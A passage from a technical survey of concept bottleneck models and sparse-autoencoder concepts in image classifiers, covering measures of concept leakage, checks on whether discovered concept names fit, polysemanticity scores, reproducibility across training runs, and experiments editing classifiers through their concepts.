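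Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100 with two absurd concept lists, one of 2,500 random strings such as "yeoxs" and one of words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". With either list, a linear CBM was more than 85% accurate, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe.

A linear CBM's explanations can still be right. If the vector for "red wing" detects red wings, its contribution to the answer is meaningful, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it does. Limiting the number of nonzero weights helps, because a class with only five nonzero weights must get its score from five concepts, and five random strings are unlikely to be enough to classify images accurately.

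The same algebra applies to Hybrid CBM's learned vectors. It doesn't apply to Discover-then-Name, because that method's SAE sets negative scores to zero, which is a nonlinear step. But AnyBottle's results with randomly chosen concepts suggest that the choice of concepts may still hardly affect accuracy, because an SAE dictionary is so large.

Tapli and colleagues address this by computing the concept scores with two layers instead of one, setting negative values to zero in between. The choice of concepts then clearly mattered. Replacing GPT-3's list with random strings reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points and made the results vary much more between training runs.

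Tapli and colleagues' results don't support their strong claim that the nonlinear step forces predictions to "genuinely pass through the concept space". The distilled model from the previous section was 85.5% accurate with GPT-3's concepts and still about 60% accurate with random strings. Random guessing among a hundred classes would be right about 1% of the time, so the model must be using information other than the concepts' meanings. The soft CBMs tested on PartImageNet also computed their scores with nonlinear networks, and they still leaked.

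### How much of a prediction bypasses the concepts

Information in a residual channel doesn't pass through the concept scores, so measuring it requires a different test. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose to switch the channel off and count how often the answer stays the same. To do this, they replace the channel's output with values that don't depend on the input, for example by averaging over the values it takes across the training data. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is then

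SIS = inputs with the same answer either way / all inputs

Suppose a bird model scores its two concepts without leakage and uses a residual to tell species A from species B. It is always right with the residual, but labels both species as A without it. Removing the residual changes the answer only for species B, a quarter of the birds, so SIS is 75%. Unlike the concept contribution figure for Steerling-8B, this score can't be inflated by large contributions that cancel out.

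Debot and Marra tested five designs on CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities with concepts such as "blond hair", and on MNIST-Addition, where the task is to add two handwritten digits and the known concepts are sufficient. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, even on MNIST-Addition with a final network flexible enough to work out the sum from the concepts alone. A model may therefore rely on its residual even when the concepts are sufficient for the task.

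They then added a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the residual. A heavier penalty makes the model depend more on its concepts but usually lowers its accuracy. The drop can be small. On CelebA, the most accurate model with a linear final layer scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. For predicting whether a person was young, the largest weights shifted from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty also made models respond better to interventions. It raised SIS more than randomly dropping the residual during training did. Guide Labs used a technique similar to this random dropping for Steerling-8B.

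On MNIST-Addition, models with a linear final layer were either very accurate but fully dependent on the residual, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain why with a simpler task, in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear layer can't compute this from the two concepts alone. But if one residual unit encodes "the first without the second" and another encodes "the second without the first", the layer can get the answer by adding them.

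Both units raise accuracy, but neither adds information beyond the known concepts. So a residual can improve accuracy even when no concept is missing. This is a problem for methods like CT-CBM, which adds concepts until the residual hardly helps, because some of the residual's contribution may only make up for a final layer that is too simple.

SIS also can't detect leakage inside the concept scores. An ordinary soft CBM has no residual to switch off, so its SIS would be 100% even on PartImageNet.

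### Training a score to carry only its concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the way CBMs are trained. The concept loss trains each score to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In principle, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy this loss.

Their minimal CBM (MCBM) adds a penalty for each concept. For yes-or-no concepts, it is proportional to

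γ · (score − target)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. These scores are on an unbounded scale. Under the usual conversion to probabilities, 0.95 corresponds to about 2.94 on this scale and 0.70 to about 0.85. Leaving out γ, the red-wing penalty is therefore close to zero for species A and about 4.6 for species B. Training pulls both scores towards 3, which removes the difference that told the classifier which species it was. MCBM also adds random noise to the scores, which makes any small differences that remain harder to use.

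To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties off the concept list. They then measured how much a model's scores reduced uncertainty about these properties, beyond what the true concepts explained. The table shows this reduction as "hidden information", along with task accuracy. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects, AwA2 contains photographs of animals, and CIFAR-10 and CUB appeared in earlier sections.

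| Dataset | Hidden information, CBM | Hidden information, MCBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, MCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The MCBM columns show results with the strongest penalty. On the first two datasets, that penalty removed all the measured hidden information, and accuracy fell to about the level of two CBMs that put a bottleneck after the scores. Most of the ordinary CBM's near-perfect accuracy there had therefore come from leakage. Ordinary CBMs also kept information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, for example, their scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation.

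The penalty worked much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it hardly reduced the hidden information, so the remaining 70.5% accuracy may still depend on leakage. In *CBM-Bench*, MCBM was 72% accurate on PartImageNet, about 60 points more than the true concepts allow. On CUB, it had the highest task accuracy of the six CBMs, at 74%, even though it predicted only 72% of the concepts correctly, compared with 95–96% for the others. Those answers seem unlikely to have come mainly from the listed concepts.

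MCBM made interventions more reliable. With weak or medium penalties, it benefited more from corrections than the other models on CIFAR-10 and CUB. Correcting many concepts sometimes made ordinary CBMs worse.

### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without any leakage may be too inaccurate to use. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies the missing information and leaves each known concept in a separate part of the model that people can correct.

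To encourage this, the method adds a loss that penalizes wrong answers given after all the known concepts are set to their true values. This loss is similar to the penalty for ignored corrections in residual stochastic CBMs. The main test used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without them. The model with the extra units detected the known concepts almost as well as the CBM and responded better to corrections.

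Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts. Two CBMs that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a model with the 500 units but without the extra loss shared 2.0 with the CBM.

This is good evidence that people can correct a model despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its answers. The largest weights may match even if hundreds of smaller weights on the unlabelled units add up to more, and almost 26 points of accuracy depended on those units. Measuring SIS would show how often those units change the answer.

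Espinosa Zarlenga replies that, with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But explaining a bird's species is different from explaining the model's answer. A hard CBM with 22 concepts can't fully explain what makes a bird belong to its species, but a person can completely trace the model's answer because it depends only on those 22 scores. Which model is better depends on whether the user mainly needs accurate answers that respond to corrections or a full account of how the model reached each answer.

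### Testing concepts that have no labels

Most leakage tests compare a predicted concept with its true value, which is usually unknown for a discovered concept. *CBM-Bench* therefore measures leakage only in models trained with concept labels, which excludes five of the CBMs it tests.

One way around this is to test a method on data where the true values are known. Skirzyński and colleagues did so for four designs trained on discovered concepts in their synthetic benchmark. CTL was 0.05 for an ordinary CBM, 0.10 for a concept embedding model and 0.11 for a probabilistic CBM. It was 0.002 for an energy-based CBM, but that model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low CTL is therefore a good sign only if the prediction depends on the concept scores.

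Park tested the label-free CBM, which normally trains without concept labels, on data that has them. Setting every concept to its true value made a hard CBM more accurate but made the label-free CBM much less accurate, a sign of strong leakage. In the other test, Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so any accuracy above chance must come from other information.

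Some checks need no true concept values:

| Test | Needs true concept values | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | Yes | Extra information about the answer in a score |
| Setting all concepts to their true values | Yes | Whether the classifier expects more than the concepts |
| Replacing the list with random strings | No | Whether accuracy depends on which concepts are listed |
| Making the scores hard and retraining | No | Whether accuracy depends on values between 0 and 1 |
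| SIS | No | How often a residual changes the answer |

The concept list is easy to replace in models that start from phrases. For SAE concepts, the closest equivalent is to choose directions at random, as in the AnyBottle experiment. AnyBottle also needed more concepts when its scores were hard, meaning they recorded only whether each concept was present. Its soft scores therefore probably carried extra information, though some of that could be how strongly each concept appeared.

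Tapli and colleagues propose another check that needs no labels and can reject a bad concept list before anyone trains a CBM. For each image, it takes the 100 highest concept scores, converts them into shares that add up to 1, and computes their entropy. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of about 4.61 when all 100 shares are equal. On ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for the Roman law terms and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on CUB, where the human concepts averaged 4.31 and the Roman law terms 4.49. Because the check comes before training, it can't detect leakage in the finished model.

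Leakage isn't well defined for a discovered concept without a name. If an SAE direction scores 0.95 for species A and 0.70 for species B, that difference may be part of what the direction represents. It becomes leakage only once someone names the direction "red wing", because the score then contains information that the name doesn't cover. M-CBM makes leakage measurable by having GPT-4.1 label images according to each name. Researchers could compute CTL against those labels, but the result would depend on how accurately GPT-4.1 applied them.

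## Do discovered concepts mean what their names say?

A discovered concept usually gets its name after training, from a method that never checks whether the name fits. Three different things can be wrong:

- The concept has no clear meaning. In a survey about Discover-then-Name, Rao and colleagues showed participants a sample concept called "specified", whose highest-scoring images had nothing obvious in common.
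- The concept is clear, but its name is wrong. AnyBottle's naming agent called one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet". Stammer and colleagues noticed that several of the images behind it more plausibly show the handle of a chainsaw.
- The name is right, but the classifier uses the concept for the wrong reason. Rao and colleagues trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs that showed waterbirds only on water backgrounds. Three of its five concepts for waterbirds were "landing", "beach" and "canoeing".

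Anyone can replace a wrong name without changing the model, but a better name won't help if the concept has no meaning. If the classifier misuses a concept, the fix requires changing the classifier or its training data. A model can have all three problems and still be highly accurate.

### Why nearest-word naming always returns a name

Discover-then-Name gives each concept the word whose CLIP vector is most similar to the concept's direction. Some word is always the most similar, even if none is close, so a direction that is pure noise still gets a name. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the cosine similarity between such a direction and any given word will usually be within about 0.06 of zero. The best match among 20,000 words would have a similarity of about 0.13 if their vectors were scattered evenly and independently. Real word vectors are not scattered evenly, so the true figure would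 differ.

Requiring a minimum similarity would let the method leave some concepts unnamed. When Zaigrajew and colleagues checked the names in one MSAE, only 140 out of thousands passed. But similarity can be low either because the direction is meaningless or because the vocabulary lacks the right word.

A concept's name depends heavily on the vocabulary, as the two "bridge" concepts that became "Prague" and "Lisbon" showed. No vocabulary has a word for a concept that people do not yet have, so the method would give it the nearest existing word. The new discovery would then look like an ordinary concept with a poorly matched name.

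Rao and colleagues also compared named concepts with human labels for 102 attributes of scenes. They named each concept after one of these attributes, dropped concepts that matched their names poorly, and merged those with the same name. For each image, they took all the attributes included by either the concepts or the human labels and calculated the share included by both. This share averaged 18.3%, slightly worse than the 22.0% they got by using CLIP's similarity to the attribute words directly. An earlier method had scored 15.7% in a similar test.

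### Do a concept's images look alike?

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues tested five CBMs that train without concept labels. Discover-then-Name, MSAE and CFM get their concepts from SAEs, DCBM clusters image regions, and SALF-CBM uses CLIP to train concept detectors for different parts of an image. The tests don't use the concepts' names, so they can show whether a concept has one clear meaning but not whether its name is right.

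Semantic coherence measures whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image, a heat map estimates which parts raised the concept's score. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, produces a vector for each part, and the method averages these vectors, giving hotter parts more weight. This average vector represents what the concept responded to in that image. Coherence is the mean cosine similarity between the images' average vectors, taken over all pairs of images. If a concept responds to wheels in two images and to sky in a third, the three similarities might be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, for a coherence of 0.4.

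Coherence was low for all five models, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where the labelled parts are small. MSAE had the highest average, but its concepts ranged from completely incoherent to highly coherent.

The measure itself probably explains some of this. Six CBMs trained with human concept labels averaged only 46–52% on CUB and 34–40% on Pascal-Part, although most predicted the concepts very accurately. Alshami and colleagues suspect the heat maps are too broad and often cover the whole object instead of the part.

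Coherence also depends on how often a concept is active. On CUB, Discover-then-Name had an average of 615 active concepts per image out of the 1,257 that were ever active, so each of these was active in about half of the images on average. For CFM, the average was 1.5% of the images. For DCBM and SALF-CBM, the measure counts every concept in every image. A concept could respond clearly to wheels in its top images and weakly to many different things elsewhere, and both responses would count equally. Low coherence is therefore more worrying for CFM than for DCBM.

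### One meaning or several?

Two other scores use only the 15 images in which a concept scores highest. The Concept Polysemantic Entropy score (CPE) is based on descriptions. It cuts out the region that the concept responded to in each image, has a multimodal model describe it in short phrases, and groups phrases with similar meanings. If qₐ is the share of phrases in group a and there are n groups, then

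CPE = −Σ qₐ log qₐ / log n

A concept whose phrases are split evenly between groups scores 1. If 12 phrases are about wheels and three are about headlights, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the score is 0.72, which is quite high for a concept that mostly means "wheel". When there are too few groups, the method also adds artificial groups of one phrase each, so even a perfectly consistent concept scores above 0.

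Alshami and colleagues point out that descriptions can miss fine visual differences, and that the result depends on how the method cuts out the regions. They proposed the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS), which works without descriptions:

1. For each of the 15 images, compute the same weighted average of DINOv2 vectors as for semantic coherence.
2. Divide the 15 vectors into two clusters of similar vectors, then repeat with three, four, five and six clusters. Discard any division in which a cluster is too small.
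3. For each vector, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Compute (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. The average over all vectors is the silhouette score.
4. Keep the division with the highest silhouette score. If that score reaches a chosen threshold, count the concept as polysemantic.

A model's VPS is the share of its concepts that count as polysemantic. For a concept that responds to wheels in ten images and faces in five, a might be 0.2 and b 0.8, giving a silhouette score of 0.75. If all 15 images show similar wheels, any division is arbitrary, and a and b might be 0.40 and 0.44, giving a score of about 0.09.

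The table shows results on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with a threshold of 0.10.

| Model | Semantic coherence | VPS |
|---|---|---|
| MSAE | 0.349 | 39% |
| CFM | 0.267 | 33% |
| DCBM | 0.194 | 38% |
| Discover-then-Name | 0.185 | 62% |
| SALF-CBM | 0.160 | 65% |

DCBM does well on VPS but poorly on coherence, perhaps because VPS ignores the many images in which its concepts score low.

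CFM and MSAE also had the lowest VPS on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. At low thresholds, this remained true when Alshami and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with either of two other vision models. At higher thresholds, the differences shrank and some rankings changed. With a strict enough threshold, most concepts in all five models counted as having one meaning, so the percentages are hard to interpret without the threshold.

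VPS can also miss concepts with no clear meaning. If the 15 images have nothing in common, their vectors may not form separate clusters. The silhouette score is then low, so VPS counts the concept as having a single meaning.

The two scores rank the models differently. All five models scored as highly polysemantic on CPE, with CFM and MSAE among the worst, but those two were among the best on VPS. Alshami and colleagues trust VPS more because its results match the top images they inspected and earlier user studies. But those studies came from the papers that introduced the models, and two of the CBM-Bench researchers had also worked on CFM.

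Their own user study provides more direct evidence. It randomly assigned 45 participants to three groups of concepts, 60 concepts in total. Each question showed five highlighted image regions, and participants judged how polysemantic the concept was. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.698, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The rank correlation with their judgements was 0.513 for VPS and 0.175 for CPE. VPS seems the better score, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how people ranked the concepts.

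The reported p-values, 0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE, are strange. If both correlations were calculated from the same 60 concepts, the stronger one would have the smaller p-value, and a correlation of 0.175 would have a p-value of about 0.18, which is not significant. The two calculations may have used different numbers of data points. Alshami and colleagues also caution that the study does not establish a significant difference between the two correlations.

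### Why distinct directions don't prove distinct meanings

For the three models with SAEs, CBM-Bench also measures how distinct the directions in the dictionary are. The score for direction dᵢ is

1 − average of max(0, cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)) over all other directions dⱼ

All three models scored high, with CFM and MSAE closest to 1, but it is hard to score low. Suppose a dictionary of 6,144 directions consisted entirely of identical pairs, with each pair at right angles to all the others. Half of the dictionary would be redundant, yet it would score 1 − 1/6,143, or 0.9998. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space, like the one Discover-then-Name's SAE used here, would score about 0.99.

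Two directions at right angles can still mean the same thing to a person. For example, one might respond to wheels seen from the side and the other to wheels seen from the front. A direction unlike any other can also respond to both wheels and faces. Alshami and colleagues describe the score as a check for geometric redundancy, not a measure of meaning.

### Would another training run find the same concepts?

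An SAE starts training from random weights. If its concepts were already in the encoder, SAEs with different starting weights should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on three language models. In one case, two SAEs with about 131,000 concepts, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them.

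*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes how to count the concepts that two dictionaries share. Researchers compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, then pair the directions one to one to maximize total similarity. They pair the encoder weights that detect the concepts in the same way. By the strictest criterion, a concept is shared only if both pairings match it with the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7.

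Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK SAEs depend more on the random start than SAEs with the ordinary penalty, even with similar numbers of active concepts. MSAE, CFM and AnyBottle all use variants of TopK, which avoids shrinkage but may make their concepts less reproducible.

*Aligned Training* (2026) presents a training method that makes dictionaries from different runs more similar, and tests it on the language model Gemma 2 2B. An earlier solution, archetypal SAEs, builds each direction as a weighted average of data points. *Aligned Training* argues that archetypal SAEs seemed stable only because the compared runs had started from the same weights.

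The concepts that fail to reappear are not necessarily noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each concept was to reappear in a new run. Stable concepts contributed most of what the SAE needed to rebuild the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. But groups of unstable concepts often covered the same part of the vector space in every run, though each SAE divided it differently.

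For example, suppose one SAE finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Each set consists of three directions at right angles, and the two sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so with a cutoff of 0.7 the two SAEs share no concepts.

This weakens the sense in which an SAE "discovers" a concept. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating its concepts as a useful way to break down a network's activity, not as a complete list of what the network uses. Similarly, one could reasonably sort photographs of dogs by breed or by pose. A concept that appears in only one run may still be clear and useful. One that recurs in several runs is more likely to reflect the encoder than the random start, but recurrence is not evidence that the concept's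 name is right.

Papers on discovered concepts rarely include this source of variation. Stammer and colleagues averaged AnyBottle's results over three random seeds, but every run used the same pretrained SAE. The 30% figure comes from a language model, and the share could be higher or lower for image encoders.

### How much do SAE concepts overlap with human ones?

Another way to judge an SAE is to check whether it finds concepts people already have. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) uses CBMs trained on human concepts as the reference. CBMs and SAEs each have a set of concept directions, and neither gives concepts negative scores. The vectors a model can build by adding its directions in nonnegative amounts form a cone. In two dimensions, for example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a cone covering the quarter of the plane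 where both coordinates are nonnegative.

Coverage measures how much of the human concepts lies inside the SAE's cone. For each human concept's direction, the method finds the closest vector it can build from a few SAE directions. It then divides the total squared length of these approximations by that of the original directions. If we ignore the preference for few directions, (0.6, 0.8) has a coverage of 1 because it lies inside the example cone. The closest vector in the cone to (−0.6, 0.8) is (0, 0.8), which gives a coverage of 0.64.

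Rocchi and colleagues combined coverage with three other measures:

- Alignment finds the human concept most strongly correlated with each SAE concept, once by comparing their directions and once by comparing their scores across images. The table shows the average of the two.
- R² is the share of the variation in the human concepts' scores that a linear model can predict from all the SAE's scores together.
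- F1 compares the 20 most active concepts of each kind in the same image, after matching each SAE concept to its closest human one. It is 1 if the two sets agree completely.

They first compared a trained TopK SAE with one that had random, untrained weights. Two of their six comparisons were:

| Dataset and encoder | SAE | Coverage | Alignment | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-50 | Trained | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
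| CUB, ResNet-50 | Random | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Trained | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Random | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The trained SAE did better than the random one on every measure except coverage, where the random one was far ahead in all six comparisons. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions point all over the space, so their cone can contain almost anything, including the human concepts. High coverage therefore does not prove that an SAE has found those concepts.

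The trained SAE's low coverage still fits poorly with their hypothesis that a good SAE's cone should contain the human concepts. One possible reason is that the two kinds of direction have different purposes. A CBM's directions are weights for detecting a concept, and a good gull detector might subtract evidence of beaches. An SAE uses its directions to reconstruct the encoder's vector, and it can only add them. Coverage also depends on the SAE's design. With the ordinary penalty instead of TopK, coverage on CUB rose from about 0.25 to 0.73 for the same encoder.

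R² can also be misleading, because many meaningless concepts can together carry enough information to reconstruct the meaningful ones. On CUB, scores from the random SAE predicted 85% of the variation in the human concepts' scores. F1 is more demanding because it compares individual concepts, and it never exceeded 0.18 in the six comparisons. SAEs and people therefore seem to divide up the same information quite differently.

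Larger dictionaries improved coverage and R², but their individual directions matched human concepts less well. The best compromise was a dictionary with about twice as many directions as the encoder's vector has dimensions. The ratio is eight in Discover-then-Name and 16 in AnyBottle, so both may split human concepts into pieces that are harder to name.

Rocchi and colleagues regard human concepts as only a partial reference, since people choose them and label them imperfectly. A concept that is new to people would count as a failure against this reference, as it would in Hill and colleagues' matching test.

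### Asking people whether a name fits

None of the measures in CBM-Bench or the work on concept cones checks the names themselves. The most direct way to check them is to ask people, as the survey about Discover-then-Name did for its 15 SAE concepts. Rao and colleagues had picked these in equal numbers from concepts with high, intermediate and low similarity to their names. Participants rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the images shared an understandable concept, and that the name described it. They could answer "not applicable" to the second if they saw no common concept.

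These two questions separate concepts with no clear meaning from clear concepts with the wrong name, and the survey found both. The SAE's names were generally more accurate than those given to the individual numbers in CLIP's vector, but some concepts with consistent images still had inaccurate names. The survey covered only 15 SAE concepts, too few to show how common each problem is. Participants also saw the name and the images together, which can make a loose fit seem right. A stricter test would show people only the name and ask them which new images will score high, as AnyBottle's automated test does with documents.

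Top images also don't show which of two things a concept tracks when the two usually occur together. Rao and colleagues mention a concept called "plane" that was active for an airport terminal. If planes and airports appear together in all the top images, either name fits equally well. To find out which is right, someone has to remove the plane from an image and see whether the concept's score falls.

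### Naming concepts by editing images

AnyBottle automates such experiments with MAIA, an AI agent that can generate and edit images and measure how a concept's score changes. AnyBottle instructs the agent to treat a label such as "dog" as a starting hypothesis, then work out whether the concept depends on shape, texture, colour, the whole object or one part of it, or the background. The agent can recolour an image, blur the texture while keeping the outline, or crop out a single part. After at most 25 rounds, it names and describes the concept and rates its own confidence.

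Suppose the top images for a concept all show huskies, and the agent measures these scores:

| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.90 |
| Fur recoloured brown | 0.88 |
| Snow replaced with grass | 0.87 |
| Ears only | 0.80 |
| Pointed ears made floppy | 0.10 |

In a hypothetical example, the name "husky" fits every top image, but the edits show that the concept responds to pointed ears. One of AnyBottle's real concepts for dog breeds is named "erect pointed animal ear at top of head".

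The agent's names are still only proposals. Stammer and colleagues concluded that the name fuel nozzle, for example, was more specific than the underlying pattern, which was some kind of mechanical object with a handle. Several features of the set-up could lead to such mistakes. The prompt allows the agent to answer without any experiment if the top images seem decisive. To save memory, the agent also reasons from a written summary of the top four images instead of the images themselves. The same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes the summary and runs the experiments, so its misreadings may go uncorrected. An edit can also change more than intended, for example if recolouring the fur alters the lighting. Stammer and colleagues list checking the agent's names, by people or automatically, as future work.

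Even a concept that people named and labelled may not mean what its name says. CBM-Bench includes SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one feature replaces another. Six CBMs trained on CUB's labels recognised the new feature in only 28–34% of cases and still predicted the old one in 39–50%. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised which features go with which species. If so, a concept called "red wing" may partly detect species that usually have red wings. Discovered concepts should also be tested with images like these.

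Testing every concept this way would be impractical for an SAE with thousands, so it makes sense to start with the most influential concepts for each class. In CBM-Bench, removing a few of these sharply reduced the accuracy of most of the five CBMs. CFM's accuracy fell more gradually on CUB and PartImageNet, so more of its concept names would need checking.

Experiments on a concept can't show whether it is a good basis for the classifier's predictions. For example, "beach" may be an accurate name for a concept that detects beaches, and editing the image would confirm this, but someone who knows about birds still has to notice that a beach is a poor reason to call a bird a waterbird.

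## Can people use discovered concepts?

A person can correct the model by replacing a known concept's predicted score with its true value, as Koh and colleagues did with knee X-rays. A discovered concept has no recorded true value. Someone who sees a beach in a photograph can tell that the concept "beach" is present, but not whether its score should be 0.4 or 4, because an SAE's scores have no fixed scale.

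People can still raise the score, lower it or set it to zero, which affects one prediction. They can also change the weight that the final classifier gives the score, which affects all later predictions. Most experiments have changed weights, which is often easier because it doesn't require knowing the right score for any photograph.

### Removing concepts from a classifier

The early experiments, from 2022, used concepts from fixed lists. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained post-hoc CBMs on photographs with a misleading pattern. In one case, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, but the test photographs showed tables without dogs. The researchers then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. In a second version, they also scaled up the remaining positive weights to keep the total the same:

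new weight = old weight × (1 + total removed / total remaining)

If "dog" has a weight of 3 and two other concepts have weights of 2 and 1, removing "dog" doubles the others to 4 and 2.

Across ten such cases, accuracy averaged 65.6% before the edit, 68.6% after removal alone and 75.0% after removal and rescaling. Retraining on photographs like those in the test raised accuracy to 85.9%, so the edit achieved almost half the gain from retraining without new data. Models with a residual channel improved less, from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because the residual still carried information about the dog.

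In those cases the researchers knew which concept to remove. They then asked 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, to decide for themselves what to remove in nine cases. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. On average they deleted between three and four concepts, in about 34 seconds.

| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
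|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random concepts deleted | 60.4% |
| Volunteers' choices deleted | 71.9% |
| Best choices, found using test images | 74.0% |
| Retraining on images like the test images | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the models on average, but only eight improved them in every case. These figures exclude the other classes, which the edits may have made worse. The volunteers had only the concepts' names to guide them, so the same procedure would fail with discovered concepts whose names were wrong.

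Rao and colleagues tried a similar edit with discovered concepts, using their model for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Unlike the training photographs, the test photographs also showed waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The classifier used five concepts per class. Going by name alone, they counted "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks" as bird concepts. The other five included "beach", "forest" and the puzzling "clic". They then tried keeping only the bird concepts and, separately, removing them.

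| Test photographs | Before | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

Without the bird concepts, the model mostly classified the background, so it got more than two thirds of the birds on unfamiliar backgrounds wrong. The names were therefore accurate enough to guide a useful edit, but not fully accurate. Even with only bird concepts left, the model recognised 91% of waterbirds on water but 71% of those on land, so "gull" and "ducks" probably respond partly to the water around the birds. The test also used only ten concepts, and the researchers knew in advance that the background was the problem.

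The concepts in Schrodi and colleagues' selective CBM have no names, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to suggest changes to the classifier's weights. They gave it a misclassified image, the five most important concepts, and each concept's contribution to the wrong class and the right one. Some early suggestions were too strong and caused new errors, so the researchers used the training images to search for the best fraction of each change to apply.

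The model misclassified an image of a loggerhead sea turtle as a volcano. GPT-4o proposed raising one concept's weight for the turtle class by 0.056 and lowering a weight for the volcano class by 0.01. The search kept three quarters of the first change and none of the second, and the model then classified the image correctly. Similar edits corrected images of a tench (a freshwater fish) that the model had mistaken for an eel and a flamingo it had mistaken for a goose.

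Accuracy on the test set was 79.322% before the edits and at most 79.328% after any of them, a difference of about three images in 50,000. The edits were safe, but they fixed single errors rather than improving the model in general. In a separate user study, people strongly preferred this model's explanations to those of the label-free CBM. Participants judged which explanations were easier to understand, but the study did not test whether they could use them to find or fix a mistake.

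### Raising a concept's score

Instead of removing a concept, people can raise its score and check whether the output changes as its name suggests. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, but apparently only for known concepts. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested all 65,536 discovered concepts of an SAE trained on a CLIP image encoder.

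An automatic tool gave each concept the best-fitting of 1,197 names, and the concept's interpretability score measured how closely the name fit. The researchers then gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through this encoder. They set one concept to a fixed high value and asked LLaVA to say in one word what the image showed. The concept's steerability score measured how similar this answer was to the concept's name.

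| | Steerability below average | Steerability above average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability above average | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| Interpretability below average | 36.3% | 25.0% |

Only 18.8% of the concepts scored above average on both interpretability and steering. Of the more interpretable concepts, 49% steered better than average, compared with 41% of the less interpretable ones, so a concept that clearly detects something is not much more likely to be good for controlling it. Because the cut-offs are averages, the table doesn't show how many concepts are good enough to use. A poor name also lowers both scores.

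The SAE may also lack the concept someone wants to control. This SAE was trained on ImageNet, but none of its concepts matched 27% of the names on one list of ImageNet-related concepts and 45% on another. To address this, Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the concepts with the lowest combined scores and trained a layer of known concepts beside the rest, which raised average interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. Some of that gain comes from the deletion alone, since removing the lowest scorers raises any average.

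### Adding concepts after training

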